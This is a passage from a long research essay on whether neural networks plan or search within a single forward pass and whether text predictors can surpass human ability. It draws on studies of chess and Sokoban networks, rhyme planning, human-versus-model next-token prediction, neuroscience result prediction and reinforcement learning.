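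## Search and planning inside a single forward pass

The first words of a rhyming line have to lead to the rhyme at its end, and the first step of a proof makes sense only in view of later steps. A model that predicts such text well should therefore look ahead in some way, much as a chess player who knows where every piece stands still has to work out where each move leads. If the heuristics objection is right, the model will mostly manage without looking ahead and will fail where looking ahead is necessary.

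### Whether search is a compressed policy

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might produce networks that search. They assumed that training tends to favour compact solutions. A list of the right action for every situation would be enormous, but a program that stores the goal, generates possible actions and picks the best one can be short. It also needs less stored knowledge, because it can compute what matters in a new situation as the situation arises.

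*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that this kind of compression helps only if computation is unlimited. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles the list until it happens to be in order. With 20 items, that takes about 2.4 billion billion shuffles on average. Programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent can set millions of parameters as easily as a few, but the network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each answer. The post's rough limits are 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Considering bad candidates would use up computation that the network could use to make a better direct guess.

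Suppose a chess game has 30 legal moves at every turn. A brute-force search three turns ahead would examine 27,000 positions, and 100 kilobytes of memory would leave less than four bytes for each. A network with that little memory could search only if it ruled out nearly all the candidate moves early, and it would need rules of thumb to do that.

The post makes an exception for randomized mazes and other settings with few regularities, where a network may well learn to search because no other method needs less computation. The argument also doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour that works without search. A thermostat, for example, acts on the difference between the actual and desired temperatures without considering alternatives.

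John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who expects trained systems to search, replied that some heuristics work for a very wide range of problems. He added that search is recursive, since solving a problem often means solving smaller problems in the same way. He and the post's author also disagreed about the word "search". The author considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, while Wentworth uses the word for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. In Wentworth's view, trying every option is the crudest version of search, and skilled human problem-solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. The author answered that a person who weighs a few dozen possibilities isn't doing anything very search-like.

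Much of this dispute is about the meaning of a word, but the two senses bear on different parts of the heuristics reply. How many candidates a network evaluates is a question about mechanism. Whether it can solve unfamiliar problems from a broad class matters more for the ceiling claim, and a network could do that while evaluating very few candidates.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

A layer can do millions of computations at once, but none of them can use another's result until the next layer. A forward pass therefore suits problems that split into parts the network can handle in parallel. If each step needs the previous step's result, the whole chain has to fit into the available layers.

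Theorists often model a single forward pass with threshold circuits of constant depth. Each gate in such a circuit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a set level. The circuit can get wider for longer inputs, but not deeper. Nobody has proved that this restriction is severe. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on a complexity theory blog, points out that mathematicians can't show that even one problem in NEXP is beyond these circuits, though NEXP includes problems far harder than any that computers can solve in practice.

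Part of the difficulty is that the theory allows a different circuit for each input length, even if no simple program could generate them all. The post's author used to regard this freedom as a technicality, but reconsidered because a trained network's weights hold the results of a long, compute-intensive optimization that the circuit doesn't have to repeat. A commenter objected that real networks don't have constant depth, since developers add layers as models grow. The depth limit is real, but theory hasn't established which useful tasks lie beyond it.

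Some tasks that look sequential don't have to be done one step at a time. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each one according to a rule. The obvious way to simulate it takes as many steps as there are symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) showed that transformers can get the same result with far fewer layers than there are symbols, and that gradient descent finds these shortcuts. For some automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the input.

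Parity needs an automaton with just two states, odd and even. Take the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Each 1 means "switch" and each 0 means "stay". Instead of reading from left to right, a network can combine neighbours:

1. The four pairs become switch, stay, switch and stay.
2. Combining these in pairs gives switch and switch.
3. Two switches cancel out, so the answer is even.

That took three rounds instead of eight steps, and a sequence of 1,000 symbols would take ten rounds. Counting can use even fewer layers. One attention head can average the whole sequence to get the share of ones, and a later layer can use that share and the length to compute the count and look up whether it is odd.

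Both shortcuts can fail on inputs unlike the training data, whereas a machine that flips a switch at every 1 works on sequences of any length. The pairing method fails when a sequence needs more rounds than the network has layers. The counting method depends on the lookup, and if no training sequence had more than 40 ones, the network has seen no example showing that 41 is odd. Long sequences also make the averages harder to tell apart, since 500 and 501 ones out of 1,000 differ by only a thousandth.

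The pairing method works because each combined step is a small table listing where every possible starting state ends up. The table has two entries for parity, but for chess it would need one for every possible position, so pairing can't replace looking ahead. A network can follow many lines of play in parallel, but longer lines need more layers unless the network has learned patterns that let it skip moves.

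### How seeing the answer can prevent look-ahead

Even when a network has enough layers to look ahead, training may not teach it to. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this with a simple puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Several arms of equal length lead out from a start point, and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists the links between neighbouring points in random order, then names the start and the goal, and the model must give the path from start to goal. If it works forwards, it has to follow every arm to see which one reaches the goal. It can find the path easily by tracing the only route back from the goal, then writing that route in reverse.

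Standard training uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, whatever it would have written itself. Suppose the correct path is start, A, B, C, goal. To predict B, the model already has A, so it only has to find the link that begins with A and copy the other end. The same method gives C and then the goal, without using the goal's location. It works for every point except A, the first point after the start.

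Once a model has learned the trick, only predicting the first point still trains it to look ahead. To predict that point correctly, the network has to chain several lookups, and if even one is wrong, the result is no better than a guess. As with the parity of hidden bits, a network that is nearly right gets almost no signal that it is close.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 of these puzzles. The models learned to answer every training puzzle correctly. On new puzzles of exactly the same shape, they found the right path about as often as they would have by picking an arm at random, which is 20 percent of the time with five arms. They must therefore have memorized the first point of each training path. When the researchers started them down a random arm, the models followed it to the end in nearly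 every case, whether or not it led to the goal.

These models never learned the right plan. This is a different problem from the often-cited accumulation of small errors, which can happen even in a model that has learned the right plan. With a 1 percent chance of error per token, a 200-token text has about an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error.

Two changes to the training helped. When the models had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, even those without any earlier training solved the puzzle. The second change hid the correct answer behind meaningless placeholder tokens, so the copying trick no longer worked. This made the task too hard to learn in most settings, but the models succeeded on some of the easier puzzles, where they learned the points nearest the goal first.

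The second result is better evidence about what a single forward pass can do. When a model writes the path backwards, it gets a new pass for each step, so its success shows only that it can learn each lookup. But a model that sees placeholders has to find the first point without writing out any intermediate steps. Gradient descent can therefore teach a network to look several steps ahead, though teacher forcing can remove the training signal that would have taught it to do so.

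It is less clear how much this matters for language models. In an FAQ on his website, Nagarajan says it is no objection that existing models can solve the puzzle easily, because the question is whether a model would learn a new skill from training on many demonstrations. He acknowledges that the complete failure depends on arms that never branch, which is unlike ordinary language. He also expects models to succeed if the training puzzles have paths of different lengths, and cites a paper in which transformers learned multi-step tasks from such a mixture. That makes sense, because the shortest puzzles need only one lookup and each increase in length adds another.

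His remaining worry is that a model that eventually recovers from the trick may still have needed far more data than necessary. Bachmann and Nagarajan also speculate, without testing it, that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve a plot from the backstory it has just read, but never learn to choose a backstory with the resolution in mind. Web text varies much more in length and difficulty than their puzzles do, so the result is a warning that training on prediction can fail to teach planning, but only weak evidence that large models don't look ahead.

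### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela, the chess network at the centre of the debate over look-ahead, was trained on a target that directly rewarded looking ahead. The full engine uses a search program that explores possible continuations, guided by the network's suggestions. The part of the network that proposes moves learns to predict how often the search will visit each one, with the same kind of loss that language models use (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). Leela is therefore a predictor, but its training data came from search rather than from human play. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* expressed doubt that a similar network, from the program AlphaZero, would search internally, but left the question open, noting that the network was "literally trained to imitate the outcome of a search".

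In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the part of Leela that proposes moves, without its search program. This network has 15 layers and treats each square of the board as a token. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves in one forward pass but a weaker version of it can't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook's later move to h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

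They first replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. They chose that position so that the differences changed Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. Altering one of the middle layers on the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Altering the most influential unrelated square reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

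One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking that connection, one number out of about 1.5 million attention values, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces and seem to help work out what a piece could do once it has moved. A simple probe could read the third move's square from the network's activity 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for an untrained network.

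The interventions are strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves. But Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play, so they call their finding look-ahead rather than search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for this comparison in 609 positions with two good options. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if Leela compares the two lines, although a chess engine considers far more than two.

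Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' turns, though the seventh was only faintly readable. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found handles similar patterns of squares in the same way whether they occur at moves one to three or three to five, which looks like a general mechanism. But this head matters more in positions that lead to checkmate, another head matters more in those that don't, and some kinds of position barely depend on either. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

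Leela also doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move it would choose if the computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the right move at a middle layer but ended up choosing a worse one. Some of these cases could be luck, since any of 15 layers could favor the right move by chance, so the researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 such puzzles. They found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

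About 87 percent of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The late layers favour safe play, which is a good rule in most positions but wrong in these. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it found the winning move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles. Leela's training target would have put nearly all its weight on that move, so the bias toward safety made the network less accurate at the task it was trained on. In this network, look-ahead is one of several influences on the output, and rules of thumb can override it.

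### Planning learned from reward

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels vary endlessly and offer few shortcuts, much like the randomized mazes that *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* names as an exception.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban from rewards for its results, without examples of good play or a built-in simulator of the game. Unlike a transformer, the network runs its three layers three times before every move and carries its internal state over to the next move, so it can keep working on a plan for as long as a level lasts.

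A probe could read, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a wall blocked the first attempt. The plans improved when the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting.

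They also tested whether the network follows these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's internal activity so that its plan took the long route. When the route was for the player's own movement, the network took the long way in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer they altered. When the route was for pushing a box, it did so in 56 to 81 percent of cases. Random changes of the same size worked much less often.

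*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a network has a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it time to compute before committing to a course of action.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method from the network's weights:

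1. The network marks short pieces of a path beside the boxes and the targets.
2. Local rules extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They prefer to continue straight and turn mainly when that fails.
3. Obstacles add negative values. The same rules carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets another route take over.
4. Where two routes for a box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

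This generates candidates, eliminates bad ones and selects one of the rest, so it counts as search even in the narrow sense. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it makes the network a real example of the kind of system Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. The evaluation is crude, though. The network does not measure a route's length, and tends to choose short routes only because they connect first.

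Each of these rules is about as simple as those in the Othello network, where separate neurons dealt with separate squares. But the Sokoban network's design applies the same rules to every square, so a rule learned in one corner works everywhere. After the researchers strengthened the extension rules by 40 percent, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. So simple local rules can form a general search algorithm if the network reuses them. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, but nothing in its design makes it reuse a rule across different subjects or at different depths, so it would have to learn to.

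### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning in language models comes from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them often made the model end the line with "habit" instead, and changed the words before the rhyme. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When the researchers inserted a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model could end its line with "green".

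The demonstration was striking, but it covered only a few examples from one closed model. Three studies from 2026 looked for the same thing in open models. Two of them distinguish forward planning, in which something inside the model causes a particular word to appear later, from backward planning, in which that same thing also shapes the words leading up to it. A real plan requires both, because a model can rhyme by remembering a sound and using it only when it reaches the last word.

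Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, first studied a much shorter plan. To write "an accountant", a model has to represent the noun one word early so that it can choose "an". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated features that favour "an", and switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often got the article wrong, but strengthening the same kind of features corrected many of their mistakes.

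The Qwen models did little planning in couplets. They stored the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, but it had little effect on how they began the second. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the sound from the end of the first. Hanna and Ameisen then changed the stored sound at the start. The larger models often switched to the new rhyme, but the words they wrote before it made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had.

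*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) concludes that implicit planning is universal in the 23 models it tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included base models. Each model wrote a second line to rhyme with a first. The researchers then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to finish what was left. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, without seeing the line it had to rhyme with. The model had therefore written the earlier words of the second line to lead to that rhyme.

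The two findings are compatible if models prepare for a rhyme only in the last few words. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that seem to do this, such as one for "night" that becomes active before the model writes "in the night". In one of Google's Gemma models, Maar and colleagues traced much of the preparation to two attention heads, which usually affect the output towards the end of the line. Setting up a phrase in this way is planning, but on a much smaller scale than choosing a whole line to suit its ending.

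Planning at the line break, as in Claude, seems to be rarer. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. A probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme better in larger models. But when they replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63 percent of attempts. Five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The other models, including the one with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the rhyming word at the end of the first line. So size alone doesn't explain which models plan at the line break, and a probe's accuracy is again a poor guide to whether a model uses the information.

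Ma and Rui also tested ordinary text, where a probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline using only token frequency. Such a probe could easily miss a plan for a topic or an argument, but the result suggests that models don't routinely select particular words that far in advance.

Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, in order of how much it reduces their loss, and only once simpler methods no longer help. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the same model answers questions. Learning to plan task by task is close to what the mechanism claim predicts. If models do learn this way, planning should spread to more tasks as they grow. The Qwen results suggest that it does, but they only cover models with up to 14 billion parameters.

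Training on prediction may encourage planning only weakly, for the reason Bachmann and Nagarajan identified. If a model in training fails to plan for "accountant", it incurs a small loss on "an", but it then sees the correct "an" and can predict the noun from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output puts more pressure on it to plan, because it has to continue from its own mistakes. Maar and colleagues found that models with further training after the base stage scored higher on most of their measures. But the base models planned too, so training on prediction alone is enough to produce some planning.

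## Whether a predictor built from heuristics must stay at human level

Even if text predictors learn only shallow heuristics, they are limited to human level only if no collection of memorized items and narrow rules can outperform people. Researchers can test this directly for next-token prediction, the task base models train on, by having people do it too.

### People and models guess the next token

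In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked sixty people to guess the most likely next token at each point in random passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every participant.

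Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, over roughly five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent. Tokens may explain part of the gap, since people aren't used to guessing fragments of words. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably, though this also removed many rare names, which models know better than people. The models probably hadn't memorized the passages, because similar models scored almost the same on text from their training data as on text held back from it. Pooling people's guesses doesn't seem to close the gap either. In an earlier study that Shlegeris and colleagues cite, 50 people together guessed 28 percent of the words in a podcast correctly, while GPT-2 got 36 percent.

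A single best guess is a cruder measure than log loss, but nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, 54 people played a second game, in which they compared two candidates at a time. One was the real next token and the other came from GPT-2 small. Comparisons are enough in principle. If $h(x)$ is a person's probability for token $x$, and $y$ is the real next token, then

$$h(y)=\left(\sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1},$$

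because the probabilities add up to 1. In the ammonia example, someone who thinks "normal" is twice as likely as "elevated", and four times as likely as everything else combined, gives "normal" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 percent. The group estimated the sum from about ten sampled tokens per passage.

The scoring had to stop players from exploiting the set-up. If the score depended only on spotting the real token, a player who thought GPT-2 wrote perfectly natural text should always answer 50 percent, whatever they expected the next word to be. The researchers therefore multiplied each score by the probability GPT-2 gave to the real token. For candidates $x$ and $y$, a player who answers $x$ with probability $p$ then has an expected score proportional to

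$$h(x)\log p+h(y)\log(1-p).$$

This is highest when $p=h(x)/(h(x)+h(y))$, which is the player's honest opinion.

People did worse than GPT-2 small in this game too, but this result is less reliable. Players could choose from only 11 probabilities between 1 and 99 percent, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Log loss also penalizes overconfidence heavily, so some of their loss probably came from difficulty stating probabilities rather than difficulty predicting text.

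Some models predict text better than people despite writing much worse, because a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to give the right probability to every possible one. Yudkowsky's essay relied on this difference, which already appears in models so small that few sceptics would credit them with deep inference. The ceiling claim is false if it means that a predictor built from heuristics can't predict ordinary text better than people.

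### "Width superhuman"

A sceptic can fairly reply that this superiority does not show superhuman inference. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still be a poor planner. As models get better at predicting words, their predictions first fit data from human readers more closely, then less closely. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) suggests that one likely reason is that the models remember far more than readers do, both of the current text and of everything they have read before.

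Kulveit called GPT-4 "width superhuman". No single person knows the usual wording of licence notices, football reports and Finnish tax law. Kulveit compared GPT-4 to an online shop's recommender system, which makes better suggestions to a hundred million customers than any person could, although someone who studied one customer closely would probably do better for that customer. Kulveit also thought that humanity as a whole would predict text better than GPT-4 if each person studied one other person's writing.

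The superhuman-prediction argument is partly about breadth, and a model with broader knowledge than any one author is superhuman in that respect. But Yudkowsky's examples, factoring and scientific results, involved predictions that nobody could make even with plenty of time to study the case. A better test of that ability is to compare models with specialists in the specialists' own subject, on questions whose answers neither has seen.

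### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built such a test, BrainBench, from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, for example by changing a rise in a brain region's activity to a fall. Then 171 other experts tried to pick the real version. The researchers counted the version with the lower average log loss under a model as that model's choice.

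The models were right 81.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 percent for the experts and 50 percent for guessing. Experts who rated their knowledge of the topic most highly scored 66.2 percent. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Base models did better than versions of the same models tuned for conversation, so that tuning does not explain the result.

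The abstracts may have been in the models' training data. Luo and colleagues checked this by comparing each model's loss on a passage with how much an ordinary file-compression program, which has no information about the passage's content, could shrink it. If the program compresses a passage poorly but the model's loss on it is very low, the model has probably memorized it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for models whose training data is public, scientific articles from the training data scored much the same on this measure as articles outside it. The check can therefore detect passages that appeared many times in a model's training data, but not reliably those that appeared once. A comparison by publication date is more reassuring. Abstracts from early 2023 were more likely than later ones to have been online as drafts when the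 models trained, yet the models did no better on them.

The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods, not just detecting sentences that sounded wrong. The abstracts that were difficult for models also tended to differ from those that were difficult for experts, with a correlation in difficulty of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

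The models may not reason like scientists at all. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled on BrainBench. This fits the view that networks pick up any statistical pattern, and it supports the claim that predictors learn heuristics more than the idea that they have theories of the brain. It also counts against the claim that heuristics must stay at human level, because pattern-matching beat the experts. The argument for superhuman prediction requires only that models learn regularities people miss. A conclusion that depends on thousands of weak findings, which no one has time to read, is such a regularity, even if the models' advantage is just that they had read more neuroscience than any neuroscientist.

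Newer tests are less favourable to the models. *SciPredict* (2026) asked about experiments across the natural sciences, and the models got between 14 and 26 percent right, compared with about 20 percent for experts. The experts were far better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent however confident they were. On BrainBench, the models were more accurate when they were more confident. One difference is that Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the models' probabilities, which may be a better guide to accuracy than a model's stated judgement.

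A model can't have memorized the outcome of an event if it makes its forecast before the event happens. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews research, mostly from 2025, which found that the best human forecasters still beat leading models, though the gap has been narrowing. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches with access to current information. The best model's squared-error score was 0.497, where lower is better, compared with 0.498 for bookmakers' odds and 0.667 for always giving a win, a draw and a loss equal chances. Bookmakers' odds combine many people's opinions, so matching them is a high standard, but it isn't evidence that the models noticed anything the market had missed.

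### Averaging out individual errors

A model can also outperform everyone whose behaviour it learned from without any insight of its own. Suppose three chess players face four positions:

| Position | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | best move | best move | blunder | best move |
| B | best move | blunder | best move | best move |
| C | blunder | best move | best move | best move |
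| D | same blunder | same blunder | same blunder | blunder |

Each player finds the best move in two positions out of four. A perfect predictor of their games gives the best move a probability of two-thirds in positions A, B and C, and zero in D. If it picks moves according to those probabilities, it will also be right half the time on average. But if it always plays the most probable move, it will be right in three positions out of four, better than any of the players.

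Developers control this with a setting called temperature. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, odds of two to one become four to one, and at 0.1 they become about a thousand to one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that in an idealized version of this setting, a perfect imitator of several experts can't beat the best of them at a temperature of 1 but sometimes can at a low one. This can happen when the experts have different skills. Imagine two doctors choosing among four diagnoses, one who is always right about hearts and guesses at random about lungs, and one who does the reverse. On a lung case, a model that imitates both equally gives the right diagnosis a probability of 62.5 percent, with 50 points from the lung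 specialist and 12.5 from the heart specialist's guesses. Each wrong diagnosis gets 12.5 percent. A model that always gives the most probable answer is therefore right about both hearts and lungs.

The group then trained models with 50 million parameters on online chess games, limiting each model to games by players up to a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, presumably the ones where a single blunder can lose the game. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues think the stronger players' games were too alike, and they did find less variety of moves in common positions at higher ratings. Weak players may play like stronger players who make random errors, but good players'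 errors are more often shared, as in position D.

Averaging therefore beats individuals only where their errors differ. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), treats averaging as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources, alongside selecting among their skills and generalizing from them, and finds that varied training data helps.

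Sampling at low temperature also makes the model a worse predictor of the players, because it stops reproducing their mistakes. So the limit on a model's ability can differ from the limit on its predictions. Titotal is right that log loss rewards matching the source, but a user can get better play from the same model by changing how it picks its moves.

### Search compressed into quick judgement

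Fast rules can also store the results of slow computation. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and had the chess program Stockfish 16 search for a twentieth of a second on each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

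The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without explicitly exploring any replies. The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people online, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memorized positions can't explain that score.

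Several details qualify the result. The network's rating against other programs was only 2299, possibly because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, or because people resign in hopeless positions while programs play on. The researchers also let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five looked almost certain to win, because the network tended to switch between winning plans. Although the network used no explicit search, it may still look ahead internally, as Leela's networks do by a few moves within a single forward pass. In tests with smaller networks, performance improved greatly from 4 layers to 8 and slightly from 8 to 16, but not from 16 to 32.

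The network's training labels came from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, so the experiment doesn't show that training on human moves produces grandmaster play. The network did not fully match Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues consider it unlikely that their method could do much better than Stockfish. The experiment does show that a network with a fixed number of layers can evaluate positions far better than most of the people whose games supplied them, provided that the labels come from something stronger than those people.

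Text on the web contains many answers of this kind, such as tables of logarithms, tested computer programs and the results of experiments that took months. A model that learns to make quick predictions of these answers can have better fast judgement than any of the people who recorded them. As with Nardo's Stockfish games, the process that produced the answers sets the limit on the model's judgement.

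### Many shallow steps in a row

A chain of thought overcomes much of the limit on depth, because each token a model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. A result from the last layer can therefore go back to the first, and the same circuits can work on it again. A network of 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a computation up to 50,000 layers deep.

Looking one digit ahead for carries isn't enough to add 147 + 245 + 312 + 104. But a model that first writes that the units add up to 18 then only has to carry 1 to the tens, and after writing that the tens make 10, it only has to carry 1 to the hundreds. The rules that language models use for small sums can handle each step. Together, the steps are column addition, even if no single part of the network contains that procedure.

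Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, examined how general such chains are. They used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. They chose this task because different ways of solving it should produce different errors:

- A model that relies on memorization should do best with a shift of 13, by far the most common on the web, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.
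- A model that favours probable text should do better when the answer is an ordinary word than when it is a nonsense string.
- A model that moves along the alphabet one letter at a time, with some chance of a slip, should do worse as the shift grows.

For the last of these, the number of steps for a shift of $n$ is $\min(n, 26-n)$, because a shift of 25 is the same as one step in the other direction. If each step had a 1 percent chance of error, a seven-letter word would come out right 93 percent of the time with a shift of 1, but only 43 percent of the time with a shift of 12.

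GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it had to answer immediately, and 32 percent on average when it decoded one letter per line. All three patterns appeared. Accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12 and recovered between 20 and 25. It also jumped at 13, even though that shift takes the most steps. There, GPT-4 decoded 70 percent of the most probable words but only 26 percent of the least probable strings. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

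GPT-4's answers didn't always come from the steps it wrote. With a shift of 13 and common words, it got every step right only 16 times out of 100, yet its final answer was right 70 times. It seems to have recognized the word or remembered the cipher, and corrected its mistakes. But the steps did matter. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the same level as without any steps.

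The decline with distance doesn't seem to be evidence of a general algorithm, since unreliably chaining rules such as "the letter before F is E" would produce the same curve. But this gives very little support to the claim that heuristics keep a predictor at human level. Such a chain works on shifts that are rare on the web, which is why accuracy recovers near a shift of 25, and memorized ciphers wouldn't explain this recovery. The chain's main weakness is that errors build up. GPT-4 decoded an equivalent puzzle almost perfectly when the puzzle used numbers instead of letters, so at least on this task the errors came from particular steps it did badly, not from a general inability to chain steps.

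### What systems had achieved by late 2026

By late 2026, systems built on language models had proved theorems that had been open for decades and found algorithms faster than any that people had devised. The models could not have copied these results from existing text. The results therefore refute the claim that language-model systems, taken as a whole, must stay at human level. Each token of the proofs still came from a forward pass, so if these networks learn only shallow heuristics, then such heuristics can produce new mathematics when applied over many steps.

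The new theorems don't refute a ceiling on base models, because developers had added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, and had let the models reason in writing at length. A sceptic can accept the theorems and still hold that prediction alone would never have produced them. Whether that is right depends partly on what reinforcement learning contributes, which researchers have disputed since 2025. If it mainly draws out abilities the base model already had, then training on prediction had taught those abilities, which weakens the ceiling claim even for base models. If it adds new abilities, the base model may have had a ceiling that later training removed.

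### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, this happens with probability

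$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A base model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained version did. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to take correct reasoning paths it could already take, and causes it to lose some others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because the group read the base model's working for the hardest school-level word problems it had solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25.

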